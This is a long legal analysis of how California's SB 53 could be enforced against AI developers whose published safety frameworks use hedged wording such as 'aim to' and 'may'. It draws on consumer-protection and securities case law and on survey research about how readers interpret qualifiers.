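Reading a framework against its developer would help with an ambiguous phrase, but not every hedge is ambiguous. "We aim to finish testing before release" is a weak but fairly clear commitment. A framework also isn't a contract, and courts want people to have fair notice of a rule before being penalized for breaking it.

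A court could also interpret SB 53 by its purpose, since the legislature directed courts to construe the act liberally. How far that goes depends on which purpose the court uses. In the findings, as reproduced in AGORA's copy, the legislature said it intended "to create more transparency" and added that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care". Turning every stated aim into a safety requirement would go well beyond transparency. The purpose better supports a narrower rule that a developer can't satisfy its framework by following a private practice that the published text conceals.

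The instruction to construe liberally also applies to the act, which doesn't include the developer's framework, so it bears more directly on "comply with", which legislators wrote, than on "aim to", which the developer wrote. A court could use the instruction to require real compliance and not just paperwork, but would still have to work out what the developer's sentence means.

The most likely starting point is the plain meaning of the framework as a whole, and the rule that ambiguities are read against the drafter could settle what remains unclear. The four-corners rule has the weakest case, at least when it is used to ignore why the legislature required frameworks.

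### The good-faith exception covers statements, not conduct

The good-faith exception covers a statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. It does not cover a careless statement that the developer believed, or one that looked defensible but that the developer expected to mislead people.

Whether the exception covers hedged wording will depend largely on what the developer knew about its own practice and its readers. If its staff had warned that customers were taking "aim to" as a firm promise, the developer could still say that it chose the words honestly, but it would have more trouble showing that they were reasonable. The date matters too, because the exception concerns a statement as the developer "made" it. Each transparency report is a new statement, so a sentence that was reasonable in January may not be reasonable when the developer republishes it after a year of missed tests.

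The good-faith exception begins "This subdivision does not apply", so it covers only the ban in subdivision (e), not the duty to comply in subdivision (a). In Public.Law's copy, the penalty provision lists failure to comply as a separate violation and doesn't mention good faith. A developer that honestly and reasonably believed it was following its framework can therefore still owe a penalty if it was wrong. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, so a judge could set a lower penalty for an honest mistake.

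The legislative record supports this reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists the exception among amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It describes the exception as limiting the prohibition on false or misleading statements. It doesn't identify who asked for the change or explain the concerns.

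The same analysis reproduces a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which still opposed the bill after that amendment. They objected that the bill risked "punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes". They wanted enforcement to focus on material failures to comply and companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation. The enacted law contains neither change.

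The opponents' letter asked for leniency on compliance as well as on statements, but the text gives developers a good-faith exception only for statements. This isn't strong evidence by itself, because legislators can ignore a letter for many reasons.

### Should a framework mean the same thing in every claim?

The best argument for a single meaning is that the ban covers statements about "compliance with" the framework. To decide whether "we complied with our framework" is false, a court must first decide what compliance requires. If the framework legally requires much less than its readers think, a developer could truthfully announce that it complied and still mislead almost every reader. With a single meaning, the developer would have to do whatever the public reasonably understood it to promise. The published framework would then be an accurate guide to the developer's legal duty, which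 fits the legislature's wish for accurate information.

Deception law can account for several meanings of the same text, but a duty needs a single meaning. Suppose 30% of reasonable readers conclude that outside experts test every model, and the other 70% conclude that they test most models. If the developer has outsiders test most models, the framework may well deceive the 30%, and the developer can fix that by rewriting the sentence. But a court can't order the developer to test every model for some readers and most models for others, so it has to choose one meaning. If it always chose the most demanding meaning that a significant minority held, the developer would owe a duty that most readers never saw in the text.

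Using the net-impression test to set a single meaning for both the ban and the duty to comply would also undercut the good-faith exception. If a developer honestly and reasonably writes a hedged sentence in its framework that misleads readers, the exception protects the developer from the ban. But if the misleading impression also defined the duty to comply, the Attorney General could allege a failure to comply instead and seek the same $1 million. The exception would then do very little for frameworks. A court would probably hesitate to read the act that way, though the exception would still protect blog posts and transparency reports.

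So the meanings needn't match, but they should be close. A court deciding a compliance claim should look for the most reasonable meaning of the framework as a whole, and the impression it leaves on reasonable readers is good evidence of that meaning. If nearly all of them take the same message from the document, the developer will struggle to argue that it has to do less. But a developer may have deceived people without breaking its duty to comply if only a minority of readers took the misleading message, or if the message came from something outside the framework, such as a blog post.

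### Can private plaintiffs borrow SB 53?

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones. It lets a plaintiff sue a business for violating another statute, which California courts call borrowing. In a 1998 case, the state's Supreme Court let a private plaintiff sue Lucky Stores for selling cigarettes to minors, even though the plaintiff had no right to enforce the Penal Code's ban on those sales directly.

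A customer could try the same with SB 53 and argue that a developer acted unlawfully by breaking its framework. That would be a compliance claim, so the court would have to decide what the framework requires, not just what impression it leaves.

The obstacle is SB 53's penalty provision, which lets only the Attorney General sue for the civil penalty. The law firm McGuireWoods summarized this in *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* as allowing "enforcement actions by the attorney general only". That summary is broader than the text, which reserves the penalty for the Attorney General and doesn't mention other remedies.

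Two decisions from August 1, 2013, both by Justice Corrigan, set the limits of borrowing. The California Supreme Court's *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) concerned the federal Truth in Savings Act, which regulates what banks tell customers about their accounts. Congress had repealed customers' right to sue for damages under the act, and Bank of America argued that the repeal also blocked them from borrowing it. The court disagreed, because Congress had kept a savings clause that left consistent state laws in force. A statute without a private right to sue can still support a claim. To prevent borrowing, another law must "actually 'bar' the action or clearly permit the conduct".

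*Zhang* involved a law that did bar borrowing, California's Unfair Insurance Practices Act. The act lists forbidden practices, and the court had held in 1988 that private plaintiffs couldn't sue under it. Corrigan concluded that the legislature had intended only the Insurance Commissioner to enforce the act, so plaintiffs couldn't borrow its list either. Zhang's suit could continue because false advertising was unlawful independently of the act. Justice Werdegar agreed with the result but thought the majority was wrong to rule out borrowing, because Zhang had deliberately not tried to borrow the act and the majority didn't need to decide the point.

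Lawyers summarize the pair differently. The UCL Practitioner's *Supreme Court reconfirms broad scope of UCL's "unlawful" prong* (2013) emphasized that a plaintiff may borrow any law, even one that gives private plaintiffs no right to sue. The law firm Seyfarth emphasized that borrowing fails when the legislature specifically intended to bar private suits. Both summaries are accurate, but it is hard to tell a legislature that merely didn't provide for private suits from one that meant to forbid them.

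For SB 53, private plaintiffs have the stronger argument. The act reserves only one remedy, a civil penalty, which private plaintiffs can't obtain under the Unfair Competition Law anyway. Its own savings clause also preserves "rights or remedies under existing law", and the Unfair Competition Law was already in force when the legislature passed the act.

Developers can reasonably reply that "existing law" might preserve only the claims that people already had, and that nobody could have sued over the duty to comply before SB 53 created it. They can also point out that the legislature chose a single enforcer in SB 53, while California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, in a neighboring chapter on AI, lets city attorneys and county counsel sue for penalties alongside the Attorney General. In *Zhang*, the bar on private suits came partly from legislative history, so the lack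 of an express bar in SB 53 may not settle whether private suits are allowed.

Even if borrowing is available, few people could use it. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property through the violation, and must bring a class action to represent anyone else. A plaintiff who wins can get an injunction or the return of money, but not damages. A business that paid a developer for access to its models might qualify to sue, but a member of the public who is only worried about catastrophic risk would not. Lack of standing is therefore an obvious defense to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

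If courts block borrowing, plaintiffs can still claim that a framework is deceptive, as Zhang did with her insurer's advertising. They may even prefer this claim, because a defendant accused of breaking a borrowed statute can use that statute's defenses. A plaintiff who borrows the ban on misleading statements therefore has to overcome its good-faith exception, which doesn't apply to a separate deception claim. The developer could argue that legislators had decided to permit good-faith statements, but the exception limits only its own subdivision and doesn't "clearly permit" anything. Good faith could still influence the remedy, because judges have broad discretion over injunctions and restitution.

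The Attorney General can seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost money, while SB 53's penalty provision doesn't offer injunctions. California relied on the Unfair Competition Law when it sued OpenAI in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

### One sentence under all three claims

Suppose a developer's framework includes the sentence "We aim to have outside experts test our most capable models before release." The next four pages describe how the developer chooses testers, what access they get and how it responds to their findings. Over the next year the developer releases three such models. Each time, it contacts a testing firm a week before launch, learns that the firm needs a month, and launches without outside testing. Each model's transparency report includes the lines "we followed our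 framework" and "we engaged with outside experts".

The Attorney General's strongest claim is under the ban on misleading statements, mainly because of the reports. The company did engage with outside experts by writing to them, but most readers would conclude that the experts had tested something. That impression is material because it concerns safety. The good-faith exception is unlikely to help, since the company knew that no test had taken place. The company has a better defense for the sentence in the framework, which it may have written honestly and reasonably before the first release.

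Under the Unfair Competition Law, the Attorney General could challenge the framework sentence without facing that exception. The four pages imply that outside testing is routine and contain no warning that the company will launch without it. The company would answer that "aim to" put readers on notice. If the court found that a significant portion of the intended readers were still likely to be misled, it could order a correction. The company could comply by disclosing its record and would not have to hire testers.

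To rule on the duty to comply, the court would have to decide whether the company aimed to get its models tested. A literal reader would accept the emails as proof. But the sentence, read with the four pages of procedure, requires a serious attempt, which includes leaving enough time. The company probably complied at the first release, if it didn't yet know that testing takes a month. By the third release it did know, so writing to the firm a week before launch was no longer a serious attempt. If the company had booked the firm two months ahead each time and the firm had canceled, the claim that it broke this duty would fail, but "we engaged with outside experts" would still be misleading.

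## Who is the reasonable reader, and how do readers take hedged wording?

Whether a framework misleads depends partly on who reads it. A safety engineer and someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may understand "we aim to test our models" differently, so a court has to decide whose reading counts and then find out how those people understand the wording. Experiments on hedged advertisements and privacy policies suggest that a lawyer's own reaction is a poor guide to how other people read them.

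### The ordinary reader

California's standard comes from a case about the painkiller Aleve. In December 1994 Zion Lavie, who had once had an ulcer, took Aleve for a cold after seeing ads that called it gentler to the stomach lining than aspirin. He was soon in the hospital with serious bleeding. He sued the makers, arguing that the ads also implied that Aleve would not upset the stomach at all. The trial judge found that the comparison with aspirin was true and that there was no proof that a substantial number of consumers had taken away the broader message.

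In the appeal of *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble Co* (2003), the California Attorney General filed a brief arguing that the trial judge should have considered how the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand the ads. The California Court of Appeal disagreed. It applied the reasonable consumer standard and asked whether an ad would probably mislead "a significant portion" of such consumers, as the Ninth Circuit later did in *Whiteside*. The Attorney General now enforces SB 53 and can't base a case on how the least sophisticated reader would understand a framework.

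An ordinary reader isn't necessarily careful, though. The California Court of Appeal said that a reasonable consumer may be trusting and need not be "exceptionally acute and sophisticated". It quoted a 1940 decision in which a literally true tire advertisement broke the law, even though a Firestone dealer who knew the facts wouldn't have been misled. By the same reasoning, a developer addressing the public can't defend a sentence by showing that AI policy specialists all know how little "aim to" means.

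Like the FTC, California courts judge a statement aimed at a particular group by how that group would understand it. Two earlier cases about interest rates, both discussed in *Lavie*, illustrate the difference this can make. Bank of America quoted customers a "per annum" rate based on a 360-day year, so borrowers paid slightly more than the stated rate. The California Supreme Court held that this was likely to mislead the public, even if bankers customarily did it. General Motors' finance company later used a similar method on loans to a car dealership. The dealership sued and lost because it had understood the method and agreed to it.

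### Experts who don't know the missing fact

A professional audience helped General Motors' case, but it won't always help a developer's. In the largest California case on the point, it did not help Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that sold mesh implants for incontinence and pelvic organ prolapse. The instructions packed with the devices were written for surgeons. For years, these instructions described some reactions to the mesh as "transitory" and mentioned "transient leg pain", but omitted or understated the risks of chronic pain and of mesh eroding into nearby tissue at any time in a patient's life.

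Ethicon's global medical head testified that the company had known of these risks when it launched the products. Another of its medical directors had proposed removing "transitory" from the instructions because the problems she saw patients having were "not 'transitory' at all", but Ethicon didn't make the change then.

The Attorney General sued in 2016 under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's False Advertising Law. After a nine-week trial, the judge found 153,351 violations of the first statute and 121,844 of the second, and set a penalty of $1,250 for each, totaling $343,993,750. On appeal, Ethicon argued that the judge had ignored what doctors already know. The California Court of Appeal, in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), found that he had considered it in detail. Mesh was so new that many practicing doctors had never studied it in medical school or residency, and few had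 time to keep up with the research. Several of the company's own witnesses, including some surgical specialists, didn't know about most complications specific to mesh.

The appeals court struck nearly $42 million in penalties for conversations with doctors because nobody had proved what Ethicon's staff said in them. That left $302 million, the legal news service Mealey's (2022) reported in *Panel Strikes $42M From Nearly $344M Verdict Against J&J For Pelvic Mesh*.

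The car dealership and the surgeons were both professional audiences, but only the dealership knew the fact in dispute. The surgeons knew surgery but couldn't know what Ethicon had left out. Most expert readers of a safety framework are in the surgeons' position. They may know how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but not whether the developer ran that test.

Developers should also worry about how the judge counted violations. His total under the Unfair Competition Law included 29,011 visits to Ethicon's website about mesh. That law lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted visits to a framework's web page the same way, 400 visits could bring $1 million in penalties, SB 53's maximum for one violation. A developer could fairly distinguish its framework, which the legislature requires it to post, from Ethicon's promotional site, but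 that distinction would not cover a blog post promoting the framework.

### Who reads a frontier AI framework?

SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks conspicuously but doesn't specify an audience. There are at least four candidates: people who use products such as ChatGPT, businesses that buy access to models, legislators, and safety researchers.

Ordinary users are by far the largest group and probably the least likely to read the document. Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues, in *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, suggest that privacy policies may be the least-read items on most websites, and a long technical framework is unlikely to be read much more. Most users who hear about a framework will learn of it from a news story or a company post, which may leave out the hedges. A user who opens the framework might skim the headings, see several pages about testing, and conclude that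 the company tests its models.

A business customer has more reason to read closely. If a bank asks a developer about safety and a salesperson sends the framework, the bank becomes part of a targeted audience. Its lawyers will probably notice "aim to" and can ask what it means. If the developer answers that it sometimes releases models without testing them, the bank is in the same position as the car dealership and can hardly complain later. If the developer instead points to the pages about testing, the bank still doesn't know that some models are released untested.

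Legislators and their staff are used to the difference between "may" and "shall". But they often read frameworks to learn what companies already do, and a staff member doing so may pay more attention to the general picture than to each verb. Consumer law fits legislators poorly as an audience because they aren't buying anything.

Safety researchers are the most likely to catch a hedge. They compare successive versions of a framework and notice when "will" becomes "aim to". They can also infer more from the technical detail than other readers do. Suppose a framework sets a threshold at which a model would substantially help a novice make a pathogen, and then describes a trial, to be run "where appropriate", comparing novices with and without the model. Most users would see only jargon. A researcher would realize that the developer needs such a trial to tell whether a model has crossed the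 threshold, and might conclude that it runs one for every powerful model. The hedge therefore has to counteract a much stronger implication for the researcher than for most users.

Surgeons may have been more likely to be misled by Ethicon's omissions for a similar reason. They know that a device's instructions are supposed to list its complications, and the company's medical head testified that a "surgeon should be able to solely rely on" those instructions. Someone who knows what a technical document is for has more reason to assume a detailed one is complete.

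But experts don't always agree. In *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy*, Bradley studied filings by court-appointed experts on whether companies could lawfully transfer their customers' data. Even these independent experts interpreted common privacy provisions inconsistently. A developer could probably find a respected researcher who reads its framework narrowly, and the Attorney General could find another who doesn't.

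A court need not choose one of these groups. The judge in the Ethicon case examined the materials for doctors and for patients, and found that both groups were likely to be deceived. For a framework on a public website, the ordinary member of the public is the natural starting point. Business customers become the relevant readers when the developer uses the framework to sell to them. Safety researchers would be harder to treat as the main audience, unless the developer wrote a technical report specifically for them.

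### Would the misleading part matter to them?

A misleading statement must also be material, and the FTC presumes that safety claims are material. But a developer could argue that this presumption applies to products that might hurt their buyers. Catastrophic risk falls on everyone, not just customers, and a student who uses a chatbot for homework might keep using it after learning that the developer had skipped a bioweapons test.

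That argument has some force for ordinary users but is weaker for businesses. If a company's purchasing rules require suppliers to test their models for dangerous abilities, a false impression about testing could easily change which model it buys. The FTC accepts evidence of this kind when it can't presume materiality, including reliable surveys, credible testimony, and proof that people pay more for a product with the claimed feature.

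A framework may affect important decisions by legislators and researchers that are unrelated to buying. A legislator who believes that a company tests every dangerous model may see less need to require testing. A researcher may spend the next six months examining a different company. The FTC's definition of materiality doesn't easily cover these decisions because it is about consumers' choices of products. SB 53 might cover them, because it forbids "materially" misleading statements about catastrophic risk without mentioning products or customers, and its purpose is to inform the public. If a court required proof of a lost sale, it would exclude many of the people the act was meant to inform.

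The FTC presumes that express claims are material partly because companies don't usually pay to advertise things that customers don't care about. That reasoning applies less well to frameworks, which large developers now have to publish whether customers care or not, than to voluntary statements about them. A developer that announces its framework in a blog post or mentions it in a sales presentation presumably thinks this will influence someone. The FTC also infers materiality when a company intended to make an implied claim. If someone at the company wrote in an internal message that readers would take "aim to" as a commitment, the message could therefore help prove both what the framework conveyed and that it was material.

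The Attorney General may not have to prove materiality under the Unfair Competition Law. The California Court of Appeal found no earlier decision that had considered the requirement in a public prosecutor's suit for penalties. It assumed without deciding that the requirement applied, and concluded that Ethicon's omissions were plainly serious enough to meet it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements includes the word "materially", so the issue is harder to avoid there.

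### "Up to 47%"

The most direct evidence about hedges comes from an experiment the FTC commissioned on a window advertisement. The real ad said, mostly in capital letters, that the company's windows were proven to save "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. In *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, Hastak and Murphy (2012) tested whether people noticed the words "up to".

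Interviewers recruited 360 homeowners at shopping malls in five US cities and towns and paid them $5 each. Each person saw one of three versions of the ad, chosen at random. The first kept "up to 47%", the second dropped "up to", and the third kept it but added a box stating that the average owner saves about 25%. The interviewer then took the ad away and asked what it had said or suggested. Hastak and Murphy excluded 16 people who couldn't identify the product and brand, which left 344.

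| | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" with the 25% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the ad promised 47%, without mentioning "up to" | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Said that, according to the ad, at least half of users would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Personally believed that all or almost all users would save about 47% | 26.3% | 23.5% | 13.0% |

Adding "up to" reduced the share of people who reported a plain 47% by about 13 percentage points. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but with only about 115 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so this row doesn't show that nobody notices "up to". Still, the hedge didn't seem to change what people thought about typical results. Nearly half of those who saw it said that at least half of users would save about 47%, a slightly larger share than among those who saw no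 hedge.

Telling people the average halved the share who believed that nearly everyone would save 47%, but it barely changed the share who said that at least half of users would. Only 26% of the people told the average could remember both the box and the figure in it, and even among them, 43% said that the ad promised savings of about 47% to at least half of users.

About 61% of all participants also believed that the company had done tests to support its savings claim. Some people will agree with almost anything, so Hastak and Murphy asked about two claims the ad hadn't made: that installation was free and that the windows were burglar-proof. An average of 15% agreed with these. Subtracting that 15% left about 46% who seemed to believe in the tests because of the ad.

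When the FTC settled with the window company, it said the case was not a sign of how it would treat other "up to" claims, according to an article on Mondaq (2012). When it released the study, it broadened its position and advised advertisers who use the phrase to have proof that consumers are likely to get the maximum result under normal circumstances. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What Is the FTC Up To* (2012), noted that between 25% and 30% of participants thought all or almost all users would save the maximum, and concluded that this minority was large enough for the FTC to hold the advertiser to that meaning.

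A framework differs from this ad in ways that help a developer. Participants in the experiment answered questions after the ad was taken away, but someone reading a framework can check the wording again. The ad also paired its hedge with a memorable number and the word "proven". The experiment is good evidence that people overlook a small qualification beside a bold claim, so it applies most directly to blog posts and launch announcements. Research on privacy policies is more relevant to long documents full of qualifications.

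### Vague privacy policies

*Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) catalogued the vague terms in 15 companies' privacy policies. Words such as "may", "might" and "could" made up 70.6% of these terms, and conditions such as "as necessary" and "as appropriate" made up another 7.2%. The researchers then had people compare pairs of statements for vagueness and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the comparisons into a score for each term.

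Under the model's standard formula, if two phrases have scores a and b, the chance that a person picks the first as vaguer is e^a / (e^a + e^b). "As appropriate" scored 0.70 and "as necessary" 0.01, so people would call "as appropriate" the vaguer phrase about two times in three. "Might" scored higher than "may" by a similar margin. Adding a condition such as "as needed" to "may" made a sentence seem clearer, while adding a word such as "generally" made it seem vaguer. Readers evidently found it helpful to know that something limits a practice, even without knowing exactly what.

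These scores measure how vague a phrase seems when people compare it with another. They don't show what someone who reads only one phrase would expect the company to do. A person might agree that "as appropriate" is vague and still assume the company does the appropriate thing.

Reidenberg and colleagues also compared policies written under different rules. Five banks and financial companies that used a government model form had an average vagueness score of 0.52. Five companies that followed an agreement between the US and the European Union, which specified what a policy had to cover but not how to word it, averaged 1.20. Ten companies under neither scheme averaged 1.36. The groups are small and the companies differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove what caused the gap. SB 53 is much more like the agreement than the model form, because it lists ten subjects and lets the developer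 choose the words. On this evidence, such a list probably won't make frameworks much clearer.

Clearer wording may not change what people believe. In *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) ran two experiments with excerpts from the privacy policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google. They randomly gave people either an explicit description of a practice or a vaguer one. Courts had found some of the vaguer descriptions too vague to inform customers. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the experiment on Facebook's face recognition and Google's automated email scanning had 1,441 participants, weighted to match the US census.

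Participants who read the vague policies were just as likely as the others to think they had authorized the practice. They often thought so even when they found the practice intrusive, and many had read the excerpt closely. Strahilevitz told the law school that lawyers focus on a policy's language, while other people combine it with their experience and prior beliefs.

The experiment shows that a court can't work out people's expectations from the wording alone, but it leaves open whether readers would also ignore the hedges in a safety framework and hear a firm promise. Its participants assumed that technology companies had kept the right to do as they liked. Someone with that attitude might read "we will test every model" and still suspect that the company has left itself a way out, in which case "aim to" wouldn't mislead them. If people instead believe that AI companies test anything dangerous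 as a matter of course, a hedge may do little to change their minds.

There is also evidence that vague wording makes people more cautious. In *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016) surveyed people using short scenarios with varied details and found that vaguer statements made them less willing to share their personal information. This supports a developer that says its readers understood the hedge and discounted the promise.

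The two results may be compatible. Vague wording can make readers uneasy without changing what they think the company is allowed to do. Bhatia and colleagues measured willingness to take a risk, while Strahilevitz and Kugler asked what people thought they had agreed to. A court considering a framework would want to know what readers believe the developer does, which neither team measured.

If a framework does mislead people, rewriting it in plainer English might not correct the impression. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested the usual advice for privacy notices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable type. According to the University of Chicago Law School, they created a fake survey about risky sexual behavior and showed each participant either one of six versions of a notice or a blank screen. The better-designed notices openly warned that the researchers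 would sell people's answers and give them to insurers. The design made no difference to how well participants understood their rights or how much they disclosed. Participants were satisfied whether they had seen a notice or the blank screen.

### How a survey of framework readers could work

The Attorney General could bring a deception case without a survey. The California Court of Appeal treats the challenged document as the primary evidence and has held that the "significant portion" language in *Lavie* describes the test and isn't a separate element to prove. A survey could still help persuade a judge who is new to safety frameworks.

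Take the earlier hypothetical framework, with its sentence "we aim to test models where appropriate" and several pages about testing. The Attorney General thinks it leaves people believing that the developer tests every potentially dangerous model. All the numbers that follow are invented. A survey company recruits 1,200 adults who use AI chatbots, divides them at random into three groups of 400, and gives each group a different version of the framework:

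- The hedged version is the framework as published.
- The firm version replaces the hedged sentence with "we will test every potentially dangerous model".
- The control version replaces it with "we decide case by case whether to test a model, and we may release a dangerous model without testing it".

Everything else stays the same, and participants keep the document while they answer. The survey asks how many potentially dangerous models the company tests, according to the document. Participants can answer "all", "most", "some", "none", "it doesn't say" or "don't know".

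| Version | Share answering "all" (invented) |
|---|---|
| Firm | 60% |
| Hedged | 44% |
| Control | 18% |

In the control group, 18% gave the same answer as the 44% did, although the document contradicted it, presumably because they were guessing, weren't paying attention or already believed it. Subtracting the 18% from the 44% gives the best estimate of how many readers the published wording misled, 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. That is about as large as the minority that Arnold & Porter thought would be enough for the FTC, though no court has to treat any particular percentage as decisive.

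Comparing the firm and hedged versions shows how well the hedge works. The firm version produced 42 points more than the control, and the hedged version produced 26 points more. So "aim to" and "where appropriate" removed a little over a third of the impression that an outright promise would have given.

The developer's expert would probably object to the control sentence, because its alarming admission might lower the number of people answering "all" more than a neutral sentence would. The expert might prefer a control that deletes the hedged sentence. If 35% answered "all" in that version, the difference would be only 9 points, and the developer would say that the sentence had misled hardly anyone.

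A control that only deletes the sentence still contains the several pages about testing. If those pages helped create the false impression, leaving them in hides their effect. A control should remove whatever the plaintiff says is misleading and change as little else as possible. Deleting the sentence is therefore a good control when the complaint is about that sentence alone, but when the complaint is about the framework's net impression, the control needs to contain the correction.

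The choice of participants can matter as much as the choice of control. Suppose the company also shows the hedged and control versions to managers who buy software for large businesses, and 31% answer "all" after reading the hedged version and 20% after reading the control, a difference of 11 points. If the developer had published the framework for everyone, the Attorney General could rely on the 26-point difference among ordinary users. If the complaint was about copies that salespeople had sent to those managers, the relevant difference would be 11 points, and the same text would give the developer a much better chance of winning.

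## When can "may" or "aim to" mislead?

"May" leaves open whether something happens, while "aim to" states a goal and leaves open whether the company reaches it. In the most useful cases on "may", the outcome depends on whether the company already knew the answer. In those on "aim to", it depends largely on whether readers would infer from the goal what the company is doing now.

### Three meanings of "may"

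A company that writes "we may share your data with advertisers" gives itself permission to do so. When it writes "risks may arise from misuse", it describes a possibility, often one it can't fully control. When it writes "assessment may take place before release", it leaves itself free to decide whether to do the assessment before release.

Readers can easily take "may" as describing what usually happens when it only reserves a choice. If a hotel tells its guests that "breakfast may be served on the terrace", they will assume that it serves breakfast somewhere. If the hotel never serves breakfast, it has misled them, even though "may", read literally, promised nothing.

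### Pomegranate juice and "promising" studies

The FTC's dispute with POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice and supplements, concerned qualifiers that were accurate and easy to see. Between 2003 and 2010, POM advertised medical studies that supposedly showed its products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. In one of its more careful advertisements, which ran in *Playboy* in July 2010, POM claimed "promising results" from $34 million of research and called the individual studies "preliminary" or "initial".

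The studies were preliminary. The one on heart disease followed 45 patients and stopped after three months instead of twelve. The juice drinkers did better on one measure of blood flow but not on two others. The prostate study had no control group, and all 46 patients had already had treatment that commonly slows tumor cell growth with or without juice. In the erectile dysfunction study, 53 men did somewhat better on a one-question test, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. On the only validated questionnaire, a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance alone nearly three times in four.

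Readers could learn from the word "preliminary" that the research was at an early stage, but not that some results were negative. The FTC concluded that at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would read the ad as claiming that POM's products treat, prevent or reduce the risk of all three conditions. It reasoned that "one or two adjectives" don't change the net impression of an ad that otherwise describes the results in glowing terms, especially when a word like "promising" adds "a positive spin". Judge Srinivasan (2015) upheld that conclusion in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC had said it might decide differently about an ad with an effective disclaimer, such as a statement that the evidence was inconclusive.

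FTC staff later turned this into general advice in the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which states that "vague qualifying terms are inadequate" and that it isn't enough to write that a product "may" have a benefit or "helps" achieve it. The guidance isn't legally binding and covers only health-related products. Judge Srinivasan was also deferring to the FTC's reading of the ads, as the court in *Kraft* had. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the product being juice, because a qualifier corrects an impression only if it tells readers the fact that would change their minds.

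OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes as its framework under SB 53, says OpenAI is "still in the early stages of developing an approach" to assessing harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to run influence operations. The framework also lists the risks whose severity and probability OpenAI currently estimates, and manipulation isn't among them. It adds that monitoring after deployment is a better way to address many of these risks than evaluating models beforehand. Someone who reads the whole passage would be unlikely to conclude that OpenAI has a mature test for manipulation.

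### When the risk has already happened

The clearest rule about "may" comes from securities law, which forbids companies to mislead investors on material points. In early 2018, Google learned that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for three years. An internal memo warned executives about the consequences of disclosure, and according to the shareholders' complaint, they decided not to disclose the bug. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already told investors in its annual report that concerns about its privacy practices could damage its reputation and results. It told them in its April and July quarterly reports that these risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug that October, and Alphabet's share price fell.

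Rhode Island sued on behalf of its state employees' retirement system. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived the claims about the quarterly reports in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). The court held that a warning that something "could" or "may" happen can mislead a reasonable investor if the company knows it has already happened. Alphabet argued that Google had fixed the bug before either report. The court reasoned that a three-year exposure of unknown extent pointed to deeper problems with Google's security, which a patch did not fix. The memo had also described other vulnerabilities.

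Judge McKeown (2023), in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, applied the same rule to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. An academic had used a personality quiz to collect data on more than thirty million Facebook users, most of whom hadn't consented, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had used the data in election campaigns. A Facebook executive told the firm in December 2015 that it had broken Facebook's rules. Yet in its February 2017 annual report, Facebook warned only that a failure to prevent improper access "could result in the loss or misuse" of data and harm its business.

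A dissenting judge pointed out that the warning was about damage to Facebook's business, and nobody had shown that the company knew of any such damage when it filed the report. McKeown disagreed because Facebook had presented improper access as purely hypothetical "when that exact risk had already transpired", which could mislead investors even if the damage was still unknown. Facebook had also disclosed past attacks by hackers, but that disclosure didn't cover Cambridge Analytica, which hadn't hacked anything.

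Facebook appealed to the US Supreme Court, where the Justice Department argued that the shareholders had a plausible case. The Court dismissed the appeal in a single sentence without deciding the question (*Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank*, 2024), so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands.

The rule has limits, some of which would help a developer. The event that happened must be the one the company described as a possibility. McKeown allowed the claims about misuse of data but not those about whether the public would find Facebook's products "useful, reliable, and trustworthy", because the shareholders hadn't alleged that this second risk had come true. A company can also protect itself by disclosing trouble it has already had. In an earlier case, Tesla's warnings about future production challenges didn't mislead investors, because Tesla had acknowledged that it was already having such challenges.

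A company also has nothing to correct if the public already knows the truth. Newspapers had reported on Cambridge Analytica before Facebook filed its report, but Facebook had responded that it was "carefully investigating", without confirming any wrongdoing. McKeown therefore found that the news hadn't reached investors with enough force to counter the misleading impression. A developer would be in a similar position if it responded to a leak about a failed safety test by saying it was looking into the matter.

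Courts also disagree about the rule itself. Alphabet told the Supreme Court that a risk is by definition a possible future harm and that two federal appeals courts outside California read risk warnings this way. The justices declined to hear the appeal. In both the Alphabet and Facebook cases, the courts only allowed the lawsuits to continue and did not find that either company had deceived anyone.

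A plaintiff in a securities case must prove that the company misled investors knowingly or with extreme recklessness. The Unfair Competition Law has no such requirement, and under SB 53 the developer's state of mind matters mainly through the good-faith exception. If "may" can mislead investors under securities law, where plaintiffs must prove more, it can presumably mislead readers under the other two laws.

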